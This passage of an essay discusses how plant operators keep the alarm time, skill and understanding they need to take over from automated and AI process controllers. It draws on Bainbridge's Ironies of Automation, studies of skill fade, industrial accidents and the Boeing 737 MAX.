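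Such shared failures also happen in plants with no AI. *Overfill of vapour recovery units* (2023), a notice from Britain's safety regulator, HSE, describes a unit that recovers petrol vapour at fuel terminals. When its control system failed, the inlet and outlet valves stayed open, and petrol flowed through the unit and out of the air stack. The overfill protection failed too, because it depended on the same control system, as did the emergency shutdown and the overheating protection. The notice quotes the international standard, which forbids control and safety systems from sharing a device if its failure could both cause the danger and disable the protection, unless an analysis shows that the risk is acceptable.

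At the Buncefield oil depot in England, where a tank overflowed and exploded in 2005, staff used an alarm clock to tell them when a tank should be nearly full. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, they couldn't trust the level gauges and suspected that the independent switches would not stop the flow. An accident analysis published by the JRC, the European Commission's research centre, also found that the company responsible for installing and maintaining the overfill device didn't understand that its design was unsuitable as independent protection. An operator can't check a safeguard's design from the control room, so engineers need to inspect the safeguards around an AI controller even if they don't need to inspect the controller itself.

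### Ten minutes to a limit

Suppose the level in the vessel starts to drift by 0.5 points a minute towards a trip limit 5 points away. It will get there in ten minutes. An operator who needs five minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it and act must hear the alarm by the time the level has moved:

5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 points

| Alarm set at | Time left at 0.5 points a minute | Time left at 1 point a minute |
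|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 minutes | 4 minutes |
| 2.5 points | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 4 points | 2 minutes | 1 minute |

An alarm at 4 points leaves two minutes, so the vessel trips while the operator is still working out what is wrong. If the level drifts twice as fast, the operator needs a warning as soon as the drift begins. Even at the original rate, the alarm has to sound at 2 points if the level keeps rising for a minute after the operator acts. An alarm at 1 point would leave more time, but ordinary variation might set it off several times an hour, and operators would learn to ignore it.

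A good controller can hide a problem until little warning time is left, as in the earlier example of the leaking tank. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, writes that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure. Suppose the drain gradually blocks, and the controller compensates by opening the valve from 50 percent to its limit of 70 over 40 minutes. The level begins to rise only after the valve reaches that limit. A level alarm at 2.5 points then gives the operator five minutes' warning, 45 minutes after the blockage began. An alarm on the valve at 60 percent would give about 30 minutes' warning.

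Five minutes is a short time by the standards of safety engineering. In the table that exida reproduces, engineers may assume that an operator succeeds 90 percent of the time only if the operator has more than 20 minutes to act, clear signs of trouble, suitable training and constant monitoring. They may assume 99 percent if crews have drilled the response until it is automatic, which few plants achieve. Without the basic conditions, they should assume no success. One company does not count an alarm as a safeguard if the hazard follows within 10 minutes.

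These percentages are planning rules, not measurements. The automation engineers' society ISA (2016) notes that human performance can be estimated but not calculated. The percentages could also be too generous for a serious upset, when the operator has more than one alarm to handle. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales in 1994, operators received 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion. The guideline in exida's paper is one or two alarms every 10 minutes.

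### The hardest tasks and the least practice

Bainbridge argues that automation leaves operators with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. They also have to watch the automation and take over when it fails. By then something is probably wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual but have had less chance to practise it.

Operators lose both manual skill and knowledge of how the plant behaves when they don't use them. Experienced operators can move a process to a new level smoothly with few adjustments, while beginners make it swing around the target. Someone who has watched automation for months may have become a beginner again. If the process starts to swing after a takeover, that person can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or the adjustment was clumsy. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over, and a five-minute warning gives them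 little time to find out. Bainbridge reports that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process.

Even highly motivated people can't watch something effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The constant monitoring that exida's table assumes is therefore hard to achieve with a reliable controller, and the company running the plant has to depend on alarms instead.

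Bainbridge's objection to having people supervise a computer's decisions applies especially well to opaque AI. If a company uses the computer because human judgement isn't good enough for the task, the operator can't check its decisions by redoing them and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. She concludes that if operators must monitor the details, the computer should make decisions using methods and at a speed they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient.

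Supporters of limits and takeover can reply that operators don't need to check the details, because they can judge whether the level is steady and the product is pure, and act if not. This reply is good for a level that responds within minutes, but much weaker for the reactor that is losing its cooling reserve, because the visible results stay good until the operator has little room left to recover.

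### Measured loss of skill

Direct measurements of skill loss under process automation support Bainbridge, though they come from beginners. In Chemical Processing's *Study Reveals Advanced Process Control Can Degrade Operator Skills* (2023), the consultant Dave Strobhar describes an experiment that James Henry of Lamar University ran for the Center for Operator Performance, which Strobhar founded. Engineering students trained for about three weeks to run a debutaniser, a distillation column that removes butane and lighter substances, then spent different lengths of time with advanced process control on. After one week, they had lost about 10 percent of their skill. After two weeks, their accuracy had fallen from 60 to 30 percent, and it fell no further even after six weeks.

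Strobhar expects plant operators to show a similar pattern, though not the exact numbers. He may be too confident about the timing, since a skill learned three weeks ago could fade faster than one used for ten years. He also gives neither the number of students nor the spread of their results. But the experiment shows that skills can fade within weeks, which would make an annual refresher course much too infrequent.

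AI controllers could leave operators with less practice than MPC does. Operators often switched MPC off in abnormal conditions and handled those conditions themselves. Ford (2026), in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, an article from Honeywell, reports that the AI in the Borouge pilot corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight. If that becomes routine, operators will get less experience of the situations where they might have to take over. Ford recommends explicit rules for what the AI may do and when people or existing automation take precedence, but such rules would not by themselves keep operators in practice.

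Studies disagree about whether more automation makes people worse at handling its failures. In a meta-analysis of 18 studies by Wickens and colleagues, more automation improved routine work and reduced workload, but people performed worse when the automation failed. Few of those studies used professionals in realistic settings. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews on a full simulator with automated procedures. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness and did not worsen their handling of failures.

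Wickens and colleagues object that the failure in this experiment was a valve that didn't close, while the automated procedures kept working. Each condition had only eight crews, perhaps too few to reveal a difference. In the awareness test, operators had to say which plant values were important, but not what those values were. The operators' own ratings also suggested that they felt less in touch with the task when more of it was automated.

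Both sets of results may be right, because they concern different failures. If a pump breaks while the AI controller is working well, the nuclear experiment is the better guide, and the automation may do no harm. If the controller itself makes a mistake, the 18 studies are more relevant. An operator of an opaque controller has to be ready for both kinds of failure, and may not know at first which has happened.

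### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX accidents show how badly manual takeover can go when people don't know the automation they are taking over from. Skraaning and colleagues treat MCAS, the software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, as automation that Boeing hid from flight crews by design. Boeing wanted the new model to fly like earlier 737s, partly because retraining pilots is expensive. Its designers assumed MCAS was fail-safe and would never need a pilot's help, so the pilots had no way to see when it was active or what it was meant to do.

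Early in the design, Boeing considered a light to warn pilots that MCAS had failed. It later merged this light with another system's failure warning, and left MCAS out of the training material and the manual. By some accounts, Boeing told pilots about MCAS only after the first of the two crashes, which together killed 346 people.

Three parts of the MCAS story could recur in a plant. One faulty sensor was enough to make the automation act wrongly. The designers relied on pilots to intervene if the system failed, but assumed they wouldn't have to. And MCAS operated during manual flight, so the automation could still act when the pilots had manual control. The same could happen in a plant if an AI controller kept changing the setpoint of a loop that the operator believed was under manual control.

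The comparison is weaker in other ways. Plant operators normally know that an AI controller exists and how to turn it off, as they did at Yokkaichi, where the controller had fixed limits and a stop button. They can often shut a column down, whereas a pilot can't stop an aircraft in the air. Many processes also change over minutes or hours, so operators often have more time to respond than the two crews, who were fighting for control shortly after take-off. A plant's safety instrumented system is separate equipment that can bring the plant to a safe state, and MCAS had no equivalent.

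Skraaning and colleagues suggest that MCAS might have been safe even when hidden from pilots if it had acted only when several sensors agreed, airlines had maintained the sensors better, and the cockpit had been less confusing. Their main lesson is that designers should test decisions to hide automation on people in realistic situations. For an AI controller, that would mean simulating a sensor failure and timing how long a crew takes to regain control.

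### Drills, manual running and slow processes

The best reply to Bainbridge comes partly from her own paper, which accepts that manual takeover can sometimes work. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the plant should do it automatically. If a process can safely wait several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. Only failures that develop within seconds always need an automatic response. For failures in between, well-practised actions can give the operator more time.

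This makes manual takeover much easier to defend for many columns and tanks than for aircraft. The operator only has to keep the process safe until an engineer arrives or the plant has stopped. That takes less skill than matching the AI's performance by running a column at its most profitable point, and a crew can practise it.

Drills seem to help most with clear-cut actions. In Automation World's *Improving Human Effectiveness*, Strobhar recalls a pipeline operator who treated ambiguous readings as a leak on the simulator because she knew a leak was coming. At her real console, she wasn't sure what to do with such readings. He concludes that simulators work well for practising shutdowns but less well for some decisions. Operators often face that kind of decision when considering whether to take over from an opaque controller, because an unexpected action may be a mistake or a sound correction.

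Stress is also hard to reproduce in a drill. A fairly new operator who went through a real power failure the day after a drill said the drill had helped a little, "but I wasn't scared during the drill". Strobhar tells this story in Chemical Processing's *The Missing Step in Operator Training* and recommends training with time limits and incomplete information. Talking through past events may not be enough. In a laboratory study of students, Muñoz (2022) found no evidence that reviews after training prevented skills from fading, although the sample was small.

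Some plants switch advanced control off for a week at a time so operators can practise on the real process. Strobhar considers this very expensive and suggests that an hour in each shift might work better. With 12-hour shifts, that would cost about 8 percent of the controller's benefit, or $42 of the $500 a shift in the earlier invented example. Bainbridge made almost the same suggestion in 1983, but Strobhar said in 2023 that nobody had data showing how much practice is enough.

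Companies may be able to collect some of that data with equipment they already have. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) used a simulated formaldehyde plant to examine whether records of operators' actions on the control system can help predict if they will respond correctly to an alarm. A plant that used such records during its practice hours could identify operators whose skills were declining before they had to take over in a real incident.

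The problem may get worse over time at plants where AI works well. Bainbridge worried that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. At Yokkaichi, the people who first supervised the AI had adjusted the two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Operators who joined after 2022 may never have done so for a full shift. Four years of good control by the AI are therefore weak evidence of how well the next crew could take over, unless the company has kept them in practice.
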